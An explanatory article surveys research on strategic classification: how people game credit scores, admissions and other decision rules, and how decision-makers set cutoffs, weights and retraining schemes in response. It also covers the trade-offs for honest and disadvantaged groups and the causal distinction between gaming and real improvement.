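# How people game the readable features that decide about them

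## What readable features are and what counts as gaming them

Lenders, employers, investors, public agencies and online platforms have to decide about more people and documents than anyone could study one by one, so they score them with a decision rule, a formula or statistical model that turns facts about each case into a number or a yes or no. A person can name and check many of these facts, such as late payments, years in a job, or the number of calls someone makes from a mobile phone. Once such a fact affects a decision, the people being assessed have a reason to produce it, whether or not they have the quality it used to indicate. People call this gaming the system. Computer scientists study it as strategic classification, economists encountered versions of it in the 1970s, and agencies and companies often cite it as their reason for keeping their criteria secret.

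### One loan application

A feature is a single input to the decision rule, a measured property of the subject (the person or firm being assessed). The score is the number the rule produces, and the cutoff is the minimum score for approval. Credit scoring is a convenient example because it is old. Large retail stores and finance companies adopted it in the late 1950s, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007).

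Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. Her card issuer, her electricity company and other creditors have been reporting on her, typically every month, to credit bureaus, which are firms that collect such records and sell them to lenders. In 2007 the American bureaus drew on more than 30,000 sources and held files on roughly 225 million people. The creditors report dates, balances, credit limits, and payments made and missed. A model builder can turn this raw data into hundreds of features, which the industry calls characteristics. "Late payments in the last two years" might be one and "share of the credit limit in use" another. The builder then takes a sample of old loans, keeps the features that best predict default, and gives each a weight. By a traditional rule of thumb, the sample should include at least 1,500 defaults.

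The result may be a scorecard, which the software company MathWorks describes as a lookup table that maps a borrower's characteristics into points. Here is a toy version, with invented numbers and a cutoff of 130:

| Feature | Better value | Worse value |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the last two years | none: 70 points | one or more: 40 points |
| Share of credit limit in use | under 30%: 50 points | 30% or more: 20 points |
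| Length of credit history | over five years: 40 points | five years or less: 15 points |

The applicant has one late payment, uses half of her credit limit and has borrowed for ten years. She gets 40 + 20 + 40 = 100 points, and the lender turns her down. Either a clean payment record or a lower card balance would have brought her to 130. She cannot undo the late payment, but if she has savings she can pay down the card this week.

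Applicants have that choice of routes because a score adds points together. A loan officer who judges by hand often sets separate requirements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and may reject an application that fails one of them. In a scoring system, the Federal Reserve Board notes, strength in one area can offset weakness in another. Someone just short of the cutoff can therefore look for the missing points wherever they are easiest to gain. But FICO (2026), the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, tells consumers that most lenders combine the score with other information, such as income.

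At every step, the lender uses something it can observe in place of something it cannot. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), call these substitutes proxies and identify three layers of them. The record is a proxy for what the person did, and it may contain mistakes. The features together are a proxy for the outcome that the model predicts. That outcome is often a proxy for what the decision-maker wants to know. In their example, a parole board worries about violent crime but has to predict rearrest, because that is what the available data cover. A subject can falsify a record or change the conduct that a feature measures, but cannot change which outcome the model predicts. A prisoner who knows only that the board predicts rearrest has nothing to manipulate.

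### Readable, disclosed, causal

People who call a scoring rule "transparent" may mean different things by it. Its features may be readable, disclosed, or causal, and none of these properties guarantees another. A feature is readable, or interpretable, when a human can name and understand it. It is disclosed when the people being scored know that it counts, and fully disclosed when they also know how much. It is causal when changing it changes the outcome that the decision-maker wants to predict.

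The number of books in a child's home is the standard illustration of a readable feature that predicts an outcome without causing it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), an early and influential paper in the field, starts from the finding that a child's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books the parents own. Anyone can understand that feature. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who learned that a school counted them in admissions could fill an attic with books that nobody opens. The child would then look like a stronger candidate without having learned anything.

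A readable feature can also be secret. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes how lenders in many developing countries now compute credit scores from the way people use their phones. A feature like the number of outgoing calls in a week is easy to understand, but companies usually hide the rule and refit it from time to time. The US Internal Revenue Service hides the formula that helps select tax returns for audit, and also the score that each return receives.

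Conversely, a model can be disclosed without being readable. A lender could publish every number inside a large machine-learned model, and its applicants could still not understand how it decides. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, distinguish deliberate secrecy from technical inscrutability, where even experts cannot fully follow the computation. They add that decision-makers too readily cite inscrutability as a reason not to disclose, since the owner of even the most complex model can still reveal a good deal about it.

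Disclosure can also be partial. FICO publishes the rough importance of five categories: payment history 35%, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, new credit 10% and the mix of credit types 10%. It does not publish the formula. A borrower who reads the list knows which categories to focus on, but not how many points she would gain by paying off a particular card.

What happens when people change a feature depends on whether that feature causes the outcome. An exam that tests general knowledge may lead students to study, and Björkegren and colleagues point out that this kind of manipulation can be desirable. Some designers therefore use only features with a theoretical link to the outcome. This precaution is sensible but limited, because people can fake the report of a causal feature as easily as any other. For example, an applicant can list a false degree on a résumé without having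 the education that may well make someone better at the job.

To game a feature, people must be able to change it as well as read it and know that it counts. Cofone and Strandburg borrow a distinction from signalling theory, the branch of game theory about what one party can infer from another's visible traits and actions. Signals are things the observed party can influence, while indices are things it cannot. In their example, an employer prefers tall candidates for a job restocking shelves. A candidate who is five feet one inch tall cannot grow when she learns this, but she can dispute the criterion, for instance by pointing out that short people have the advantage on the lower shelves.

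### Gaming, improvement and error correction

Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as "socially undesirable strategic behavior" that brings subjects "unwarranted positive outcomes". Someone who changes a feature to get a better decision is gaming only if the change makes him look more deserving of that decision than he is. Suppose airport police watch for passengers who buy last-minute tickets with cash. A drug smuggler who books two weeks ahead with a credit card, and still carries the drugs, has gamed the rule.

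Improvement means changing a feature in a way that also changes the quality behind it. For example, a would-be borrower learns that lenders look at prompt payment and at debt relative to salary, and starts to pay on time and borrow less. Even if her motive is entirely strategic, she has become a better risk, and a lender who now approves her makes no mistake. Whether a change counts as gaming or improvement therefore depends on what happens to the underlying quality, not on the person's motive.

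Error correction applies where the decision would otherwise have been wrong. In the simplest case, a credit bureau's file shows a late payment that never occurred. US law makes both the bureau and the firm that supplied the information responsible for correcting it, as FICO explains, and a borrower who disputes the entry is only asking for the score she should have had. The case is harder when the file is accurate but the rule is biased. For example, an applicant facing a hiring model that learned from years of discriminatory decisions might change the name on her application so that it no longer suggests her ethnic background. The decision about her is then likely to be more accurate, even though her ability hasn't changed.

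Definitions in the literature disagree about this last case. In an earlier legal account, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) define gaming as any change of behaviour that shifts an algorithm's estimate without changing the key characteristic. The renamed applicant is gaming under that definition but not under Cofone and Strandburg's, because she deserved the interview. Hardt and colleagues restrict gaming to methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules, which would exclude the false degree that both legal accounts include. Estimates of how much gaming goes on therefore depend on which definition the researcher adopted.

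Cofone and Strandburg's definition of gaming is the most useful for judging harm, since it picks out the changes that lead to bad decisions, but it requires someone to decide which outcomes were warranted. In an example they admit is more controversial, they return to the parole board that cares about violence but predicts rearrest. A non-violent prisoner hides her drug addiction, which lowers her predicted risk, and she is released. Cofone and Strandburg consider the lie socially beneficial, assuming that the policy is meant to prevent only violence. A board that also wanted to prevent drug offences would call the lie gaming, and would be right given its aims.

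The categories also blur when a feature is temporary. An employer announces that she will soon promote a hard worker, and one employee works hard until he is promoted and then slackens. His effort was real and showed that he could work hard when he had a reason to, but the employer wanted a supervisor who would keep working hard.

Four conditions must hold, according to Cofone and Strandburg, before disclosing something about a rule can seriously increase the threat of gaming:

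- The proxy is loose enough to leave room for manipulation.
- Subjects can change the characteristic in question.
- The change is worth its cost to them.
- The change raises the score without raising, or better reflecting, what they deserve.

Books in the home meet all four conditions. Height fails because people can't change it. A home address fails on cost for most people, since few would move house to improve a score. Paying bills on time fails the last condition, at least when the habit persists. The list helps sort features quickly, but decision-makers often lack the facts about cost and underlying quality needed to apply it.

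### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists described the general problem long before machine learning. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of work from the 1970s, reviewed the troubled results of a new approach to monetary control that the British authorities had adopted in 1971. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the law named after him, which is that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. The link between books and school success would probably collapse too if schools began to use it to decide which children to admit.

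In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas criticized the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. He argued that economists fit these models to people's behavior under an old policy, but that people who choose what is best for them will behave differently under a new one. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, also applies to a credit model fitted to borrowers who were not yet responding to it. Lucas concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them into their confidence, which is hard to reconcile with the habit of secrecy.

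### How a subject differs from an attacker

Gaming resembles an attack on a computer system, and the two literatures overlap. Björkegren and colleagues summarise research on adversarial machine learning as typically dealing with someone who sets out to undermine a model, often by adding false examples to its training data. A person subject to a decision rule, by contrast, is a legitimate participant. A bank invites his application and would like to lend to him if he will repay. Because his interests and the bank's partly coincide, Hardt and colleagues reject the zero-sum games of early adversarial research, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. A good college and a good student, for example, should both benefit when the college admits the student.

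Each change the subject makes also takes money or time, or carries some risk. This burden, called the manipulation cost, limits how far he will go, and the formal models of strategic classification start from it. It limits even spammers, who are about as close to attackers as subjects get. A spammer can get past a filter by deleting the link to his malicious software, but the message is then of little use to him.

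## How subjects respond to a known rule, and what the decision-maker loses

Hardt and colleagues built the standard model of strategic classification, in which each subject weighs the effort and expense of manipulating her features against the value of approval. A decision-maker who ignores this response loses accuracy, but can often recover it by planning for the response. Doing so mostly burdens honest subjects, and much of the later research studies how large that burden is and who bears it.

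### The model

The model is a game with three steps:

1. The decision-maker publishes a rule that accepts or rejects every possible combination of features.
2. Each subject sees the rule and may change her features, at a cost that both sides know.
3. The rule accepts or rejects her on the changed features. The decision-maker has made a mistake if her original features deserved the opposite decision.

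Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then responds. The third step assumes that nothing a subject does makes her more deserving, so it counts every change as gaming. That assumption fails when people respond by improving, which a later section covers.

A subject's best response is to present the features that leave her with the most benefit after costs. Her original features are x, the features she presents are y, the cost of changing x to y is c(x, y), and the value of acceptance is v. If the rule already accepts x, she changes nothing. If it rejects x, she presents the lowest-cost y that it accepts, but only if c(x, y) is less than v. Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so v is 2 in their formulas.

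In an example with invented numbers, applicants with a true score of 600 or more are good risks, everyone else is a bad risk, and the lender sets its cutoff at 600. Approval is worth 5 to an applicant and each extra point costs her 0.1, so she will raise her score by up to 50 points to reach the cutoff, assuming she goes ahead even when she would exactly break even. The lender therefore approves everyone with a true score of 550 or more, including all the bad risks between 550 and 599.

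The lender can fix this by raising the cutoff to 650. An applicant at 600 would have to spend 5 to gain the 50 points she needs, which is just what the loan is worth to her, while an applicant at 599 would have to spend 5.1. Only good risks pass, as the lender wanted. But good risks between 600 and 649 now have to game too, or the lender turns them down. An applicant at 620 spends 3 on gaming to get a loan she would have gotten without it if nobody gamed.

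The lender's accuracy figures do not include this expense. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, point out that gaming harms the decision-maker only when the subject is unqualified. A qualified subject who games her way in still gets the right decision.

### Why many features reduce to one cutoff

A real rule uses many features, and the lender could accept any set of combinations it liked. Hardt and colleagues proved that this freedom is worth nothing when costs are separable, which means that they take the form

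c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function. Each combination of features then has a price, and the cost of moving from one combination to another is the increase in price, or zero if the price falls. For example, a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for the 50 additional books.

If the lender publishes a complicated rule, a rejected subject will aim for the lowest-priced combination of features that it accepts, at some price s. She gains by switching to it if her own features are priced above s − 2, and no other detail of the rule affects whether she gets in. The lender could therefore replace its rule with "accept anyone who presents features priced at s or more", and the same people would pass, so it only has to choose s. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm takes a sample of past cases, tries each value of s that could make a difference,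 works out who would get in after responding, and keeps the value that produces the fewest mistakes. The result is a strategy-robust rule, one fitted to perform well after subjects have responded to it. With enough past cases, its accuracy comes as close as one likes to the best that any rule could achieve.

This rule ranks people by how hard their features are to acquire, which may differ from how well those features predict the outcome. So even the best rule can be far from perfectly accurate. If a good risk and a bad risk have features that are equally hard to acquire, every possible rule makes the same decision about both and is wrong about one.

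Other cost structures are much harder to handle. A change may be easy for one person and out of reach for another, in a way that no list of costs captures. Each combination the lender accepts then lets in its own set of people, some qualified and some not, and the lender has to find the selection that lets in the right ones. Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best selection is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if the lender knows who is qualified, acceptance is worth 2, and every change costs either 1.5 or 2.5, so that only the changes costing 1.5 are worth making. However, when the cost function is the minimum of a few separable ones, an extended version of the algorithm still works, though its running time grows exponentially with the number of separable functions.

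Hardt and colleagues tested the method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where people review places. The data contained 7,076 short reviews, half of them labelled as spam, and the researchers used the 15 most informative of 60 features. They used their judgement to set a cost for changing each feature, based on how much revenue a spammer would lose. Gaining followers got a coefficient of 1 and removing web links or phone numbers got −1, so these changes are equally costly. Adding words or capital letters got 0.1. They then simulated spammers who responded optimally, and compared their rule with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that doesn't account for gaming.

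If the assumed costs had been exactly right, the standard classifier would have done very poorly. For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave their own algorithm distorted coefficients and left out a cost that the simulated spammers actually faced. Their algorithm still outperformed the standard classifier once there was even a small amount of gaming. A hybrid, which treated the standard classifier's output as one more feature that is hard to fake, often did better still. The test is good evidence that the method tolerates mistaken cost estimates, but it provides little evidence about real spammers, because nobody observed their responses and Hardt and colleagues call their coefficients "rather arbitrary". Björkegren and colleagues later measured manipulation costs by hiring people to game a rule.

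### What accuracy costs honest subjects

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, gave the expense to honest applicants a name and a measure. The social burden of a rule is the average cost that qualified subjects would have to pay to be accepted. In the lending example, suppose that good risks are spread evenly between 600 and 800:

| Cutoff | Bad risks approved | Social burden per good risk |
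|---|---|---|
| 600 | 550 to 599 | 0 |
| 625 | 575 to 599 | 0.16 |
| 650 | none | 0.63 |

Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general for a broad class of costs. The rule that would be most accurate if nobody gamed accepts everyone more likely than not to be qualified. Once people do game, the decision-maker can improve on this rule only by raising the cutoff, which increases the social burden. Accuracy improves up to the Stackelberg cutoff, 650 in the example, and declines beyond it. Every cutoff worth considering therefore lies between 600 and 650. The upper end, which earlier research had recommended, is the most accurate in that range but also places the heaviest burden on subjects.

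The proof assumes that a higher predicted chance of success is always harder to reach, and that all ways of reaching the same chance are equally hard. Books in the home break the second assumption, since a family can buy them far more easily than it can acquire, for example, a parent's degree that predicts school success equally well. A school could drop the books from its rule instead of raising its standard for everyone, but the theorem does not show how that would affect the burden.

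Where the trade-off holds, Milli and colleagues argue that the right choice is usually in the middle. After a natural disaster, for example, an aid organisation wants to keep out false claims because its supplies are limited, but the people it is trying to reach may find it very hard to change how they appear. Raising the cutoff gradually can also make sense, because subjects need time to learn a rule. Self-published romance authors, for instance, traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. A platform that adopts the highest cutoff on the first day burdens honest subjects before any gaming has begun.

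### Groups that pay different prices

So far, raising a score by one point has taken every applicant the same effort, 0.1. Now suppose that it takes half of them 0.2, perhaps because they have less savings to move between accounts. They can add only 25 points, while the others can still add 50. At a cutoff of 650, the lender rejects applicants in the first group with true scores from 600 to 624, although they are good risks. A cutoff of 625 would let them in, but it would also admit bad risks from the second group with true scores from 575 to 599. At 640, the lender still approves bad risks from 590 to 599 in the second group and rejects good risks from 600 to 614 in the first.

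Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) proved in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that this pattern is unavoidable in their model. However the decision-maker weighs the two kinds of error, every sensible rule wrongly accepts only members of the group that can raise its scores more easily and wrongly rejects only members of the other group. The accuracy guarantee of Hardt and colleagues no longer applies, because someone who presents a score of 650 may now have a true score of 600 or 625. Separate cutoffs for each group would solve the problem, but decision-makers can rarely use them, especially when the law protects the characteristic that divides the groups.

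If costs are linear, scores are evenly spread, the groups are the same size and both kinds of error count equally, the lender makes the same total number of mistakes at every cutoff from 625 to 650. The lender therefore can't use accuracy to choose among these cutoffs, but its choice determines which group the mistakes favour or harm.

Hu and colleagues' main example is the SAT, an American college admissions test. Richer families have better access to preparation courses that teach test-taking strategies. The model also treats some features as harder to change than others. A student can raise her test score with a course but cannot change last year's grades. She also cannot trade a weaker record of activities for a higher score, the kind of free exchange that Milli and colleagues' assumptions permit.

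Milli and colleagues nevertheless reached a similar conclusion, using the difference in social burden between two groups. In the lending example, suppose raising a score by one point is a burden of 0.1 for one group and 0.2 for the other. Moving the cutoff from 625 to 650 raises the average burden on good risks from 0.16 to 0.63 in the first group and from 0.31 to 1.25 in the second, so the gap between them quadruples. A gap can also open when raising a score is equally hard for everyone, if qualified members of one group look worse on paper. Suppose an employer treats grammatical errors in job applications as a sign of carelessness. Careful applicants who are not native speakers will make some errors anyway, so they start further from the cutoff. Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers were at this kind of disadvantage relative to white borrowers in American data on FICO credit scores.

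Subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs of raising their scores can leave both groups worse off, as Hu and colleagues show with a constructed example. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the true standard is 0.4 for the advantaged group and 0.3 for the disadvantaged group, whose raw scores understate their quality. Without a subsidy, the decision-maker's best cutoff is about 0.398, which classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly and lets in some unqualified members of the advantaged group. With a subsidy, its best plan is to cover about 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raise the cutoff to 0.546. It then wrongly rejects disadvantaged applicants with scores between 0.3 and 0.348, and those who get in spend more than before because the higher cutoff outweighs the subsidy. The advantaged group also loses, and only the decision-maker gains. Hu and colleagues don't show that such cases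 are typical, and a decision-maker can avoid the harm by keeping its standard fixed when it introduces the subsidy.

### Muddled information

Besides misplacing a cutoff, unequal gaming makes the feature less informative. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, describe each subject by two traits. Her natural action is what she would do if nobody were judging her by it, and her gaming ability reflects how easily she can do more. As the stakes rise, the observed action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. A new observer can therefore make the action less informative for existing observers. If employers begin to check credit scores, for example, borrowers have more reason to game them, and lenders may learn less.

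In a second paper, Frankel and Kartik (2020), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out what a decision-maker should do about this. Let η be the natural action, which is what the decision-maker wants to know, and γ the gaming ability. The rule puts a weight β on the observed feature x, and m measures how easy the data are to manipulate. The subject then presents

x = η + mβγ.

If everyone has the same γ, everyone's x rises by the same amount, and the decision-maker can subtract that amount and lose nothing. If γ varies, a high x may come from a high η or from a talent for gaming, and the decision-maker can't tell which by subtracting.

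The formula also gives the size of the loss. Suppose that η and γ are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, that m is 1, and that the decision-maker has corrected for the average shift. The mean squared error of the rule is then (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term comes from giving too little weight to real differences between people, and the second from letting differences in gaming ability affect the decision.

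| Policy | Weight β | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 1.00 |
| Use the weight that was right before anyone gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refit until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Choose the weight with the lowest error | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In this case, a decision-maker who keeps the original weight does no better than one who ignores the feature. Refitting removes most of the error, but the error is lowest at a weight below the one refitting reaches. Frankel and Kartik proved that this always holds in their linear model. Lowering the weight slightly discourages some gaming, which makes the data more informative, and the harm from underusing the data is negligible at first. The improvement is modest here, but they show that in extreme cases the refitted rule is almost worthless while the rule with the lower weight is almost perfect.

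The lower weight is hard to maintain. Once subjects have responded to a weight of 0.59, an analyst who studies the new data will find that a weight of 0.74 predicts better. If the decision-maker adopts it, gaming increases and the advantage disappears. A search engine or a government agency may be able to keep the lower weight. Competing lenders probably can't, since each gains by using the weight that currently predicts best.

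Gaming can make a feature either less or more informative. In Frankel and Kartik's model, it can only make the feature less informative, because the feature would reveal quality perfectly if no one gamed it. Björkegren and colleagues note that manipulation can improve prediction when the feature was already imperfect and people who find gaming easy also tend to have better outcomes, because manipulation is then itself a sign of the subject's type.

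### When retraining settles

Many decision-makers do not model gaming. They refit the rule on recent data and publish it again. In the example above, a decision-maker who starts with a weight of 1 and keeps refitting gets 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and so on, settling near 0.68. If the data are three times as easy to manipulate (m = 3), the sequence begins 1, 0.1, 0.92, 0.12 and eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13. People game a high weight so much that the feature looks useless, and the decision-maker nearly drops it. People then stop gaming, the feature looks excellent again, and the decision-maker raises the weight.

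*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such cycles. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data it is meant to predict. Strategic classification is a special case, but the theory also covers effects that involve no gaming, as when a bank makes a risky borrower more likely to default by charging a high interest rate. The theory requires only a limit on how much the data change when the rule changes, rather than a cost function for each subject.

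Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable rules from optimal ones. A rule is stable if refitting it on the data it produces gives back the same rule. It is optimal if it has the lowest error when each rule is judged after people have responded to it. The refitted weight of 0.68 is stable and the weight of 0.59 is optimal. Retraining moves toward a stable rule, and they proved that it gets there quickly if the measure of error changes smoothly, if it curves upward strongly enough to have a clear minimum, and if a small change in the rule produces a change in the data that is small relative to that curvature. If any of these three conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

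Cutoffs tend to violate the condition about small changes, because a person just below the line behaves quite differently from a person just above it. Retraining may still stop, but at a poor cutoff. In the lender example, suppose the cutoff is 600, there is a single price of 0.1 a point, and there are equally many applicants at every score. After the first round, everyone from 550 to 599 presents exactly 600. Most people presenting 600 are now bad risks, so the lender raises the cutoff to 601, and most of them move up to 601 too. This repeats until the cutoff reaches 625, where just over half of the people presenting that score are good risks and the lender has no reason to raise it further. Bad risks from 575 to 599 still pass. A lender that planned ahead would have gone straight to 650, with fewer mistakes but a heavier burden on honest applicants.

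In other cases retraining never stops. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, repeat a simple example from the earlier paper in which a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half, and 1 otherwise. Refitting on the latest outcome gives 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and no single prediction is stable. Farina and Perdomo also report that finding a stable rule can be computationally intractable even when one exists.

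Farina and Perdomo proved that a decision-maker can avoid both problems by choosing at random among several models. The models come from a learning method with no regret, meaning that over time its average error is hardly worse than that of the best fixed model for the data it saw. An equal mixture of all the models the method produces is approximately stable, however people respond. In the simple example, refitting on all past outcomes instead of the latest one is enough, and the predictions then hover around one half. But stability guarantees only that no other model would have fitted the resulting data much better, and the decision-maker could still have chosen a rule that led to better data.

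Retraining is also difficult because the decision-maker sees only the features people present. Hutton and colleagues study a decision-maker that updates its rule after each subject and never sees the original features of those who gamed. One of their algorithms accepts everyone in occasional, randomly chosen rounds. Nobody has a reason to game in those rounds, so the decision-maker sees people's original features. If one of n candidate rules is perfect, the expected number of mistakes over T subjects grows no faster than the square root of T log n. If none is perfect, another of their algorithms limits the number of mistakes beyond the best candidate's to the same rate, which is standard for problems without gaming. Both results require the decision-maker to know which changes each subject could make. A lender that approved everyone in some rounds would also knowingly make some bad loans.

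### Subjects who miscalculate

In all these models except performative prediction, subjects know the rule and respond to it optimally. A later section covers secret rules, but people also misjudge rules they know. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the optimal subject with one based on prospect theory, the leading psychological account of decisions under risk. These subjects feel losses more strongly than gains, judge their position against a rough personal reference point, and overrate small chances of success.

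These habits can make a strategy-robust rule fail in two ways. Lv and colleagues call the first over-defence. In the lending example, suppose that costs weigh 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the default in their experiments. Each point then feels as if it costs 0.225, so applicants will buy only 22 points instead of 50. The lender has raised the cutoff to 650 to stop gaming that does not happen, and it loses the good risks from 600 to 627, who give up. Under-defence is the opposite failure, in which unqualified applicants get in. An applicant at 590 who overrates her chances may spend 6 on a loan worth 5 and reach 650.

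Lv and colleagues compared a rule that allowed for rational gaming with one that allowed for biased gaming, using six datasets, one of them synthetic. The first rule was 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate when the simulated subjects were biased than when they were rational. On biased subjects, the second rule was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the first. On a credit dataset, for instance, the second rule's accuracy was 82.4% and the first's was 69.5%. With fully rational subjects, the second rule was slightly better on three datasets and worse on the other three, by at most about 3 points.

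The comparison favours the second rule, because the biased subjects behaved according to the same psychological theory that Lv and colleagues built into it. It shows that a wrong assumption about behaviour can reduce accuracy by as much as many designers hope to gain by allowing for gaming, but it does not establish how real applicants behave. To learn that, a lender would have to observe people before and after they respond to a rule. Lv and colleagues describe how to estimate the strength of each bias from those paired observations.

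### Rules that are not linear

Most experiments have used linear rules, which add up weighted features as a scorecard does. If a standard measure of distance represents how hard it is to change features, a formula gives the subject's best response to a linear rule. No such formula exists for a neural network, because its boundary between acceptance and rejection can bend in any direction and the easiest way across may be hard to find. An earlier method had subjects try to raise their scores instead of aiming for acceptance. Some went further than they needed to, while others who could have crossed the boundary never did.

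In *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) restated the subject's problem as a search for the smallest change that gets her accepted, within a limit on how large a change she is willing to make. Standard optimisation methods can handle this version of the problem, and the new approach found far more successful gaming than the earlier one. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, it gamed a neural network at 20.9% of the data points, compared with 5.0% for the earlier method. Both figures are minimums for how many points can be gamed, because Geary and colleagues count a point only if the method finds a change that wins acceptance within the subject's limit. Earlier tests with the weaker method therefore likely made neural networks look safer than they were.

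Geary and colleagues then trained networks to withstand the responses they had found. Their main training method had the highest accuracy after gaming on six of nine datasets and tied for the highest on a seventh. It never improved accuracy by more than 5 percentage points over ordinary training, and on the credit dataset it raised accuracy from 61.2% to 64.2%. All the networks were small and of one type. Honest subjects were again at a disadvantage in one illustration, where the robust network misclassified many qualified subjects who left their features alone but classified all of them correctly once they gamed. Geary and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule can force people to manipulate their features when they otherwise wouldn't want to, and that nobody has yet found an adequate solution.

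## When a response to the rule is real improvement

The models in the previous section mostly treat every response as gaming, but people can also respond by improving. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, point out that a rule nobody can influence would be safe from gaming but would give nobody a reason to improve. They asked which rules lead people to put their effort where the decision-maker wants it.

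### Study or cramming

The incentive to raise standardized test scores can produce very different behavior. The education scholar Daniel Koretz, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, lists seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests want teachers to do three of these: work harder, work more effectively and teach more. The same incentive can also lead to reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating.

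In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a subject has a fixed budget of effort and divides it among several activities. The decision-maker sees only the features that result. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the hours she spends on each activity, feature i is

Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …),

where α₁ᵢ is what an hour of activity 1 contributes to feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function that may have diminishing returns. The rule turns the features into a score and always rewards improvement in at least one of them. The subject chooses the mix of activities that scores highest.

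Suppose a student has ten hours before an exam. An hour of studying adds 2 points to her score, and an hour of memorizing likely answers adds 3. She can gain 20 points by studying or 30 by memorizing, so any grading scheme that rewards a higher exam score rewards memorizing. A pass mark doesn't help, because she can reach it sooner by memorizing.

The teacher can change this by grading homework as well:

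| One hour of | Exam points | Homework points |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 2 | 2 |
| Cramming | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework answers | 0 | 3 |

Cramming and copying each still raise one score faster than study does, but the student would need 40 minutes of each to match what an hour of study does for both scores. If scores rise in proportion to effort, she will spend all her time studying as long as the exam counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If each shortcut were worth 5 points an hour, she could match an hour of study in 48 minutes, and no weighting would make her study.

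Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this test works in general. Some rule can induce an activity if and only if no other mix of activities produces features at least as good with less effort. That rule can always be a weighted sum of the features, so a simple scorecard can induce any activity that a more complex rule can. Whether a suitable rule exists depends only on the rates in the table, though the right weights also depend on the budget and on how quickly returns diminish.

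The result supports using features that all rise when real quality improves. A restaurant that wants a better rank on a review site can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings in both good reviews and visitors. A site that balances the two measures gives the restaurant more reason to improve its food.

A response to a rule can be harmful without being a trick. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks on a child welfare tool that calculates a family's risk score. The score includes the family's use of public services, such as food stamps, so families may avoid help they need.

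The model requires the designer to know how each activity affects each feature, and people to respond optimally. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail rules, to a wider range of costs, and to people who don't fully understand the rule or how their actions affect the features.

### Causes and common causes

The rates in such a table are claims about cause and effect. A lender might find in its records that applicants with higher incomes and applicants with more education both repay more often. Here is one possible explanation, with each arrow running from a cause to its effect:

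income → repayment ← social background → education

If this diagram is right, earning more makes an applicant more likely to repay, but collecting another certificate does not, because education and repayment are correlated only through the background that affects both. The records alone may not show which features affect repayment and which are only correlated with it.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, used causal diagrams to define gaming and improvement. They compare a person's outcome after she responds to the rule with the outcome she would otherwise have had. A rule incentivizes improvement if the average outcome rises, and gaming if it does not. Their main example is a software company that favors applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This rule produces better engineers if contributing builds skill, but only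 more contributions if contributing is just something skilled people do more. Intuition is a poor guide in such cases. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, even though it sounds as if it would.

"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that nobody can reliably design rules that induce improvement without solving a problem of causal discovery. Suppose a procedure always finds such a rule when one exists and otherwise reports failure. It is given two linked variables, A and B, and has to improve B in a setting where people can change A effortlessly but changing anything else is prohibitively hard. If A causes B, some change in A will raise B, and the procedure returns a rule. If B causes A, no change in A can affect B, and the procedure reports failure. Its answer therefore reveals which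 variable causes the other. Data on past cases generally cannot reveal that, however many cases there are, though an experiment can. The proof assumes that people can always improve an outcome by changing one of its causes, which holds in a broad family of causal models.

The same problem affects some of the previous section's assumptions about how hard features are to change. Milli and colleagues' proof about social burden assumes that features indicating a higher chance of success are harder to reach. Miller and colleagues showed that constructing a measure of difficulty that rises with a person's real chance of success also requires knowing which features are causes.

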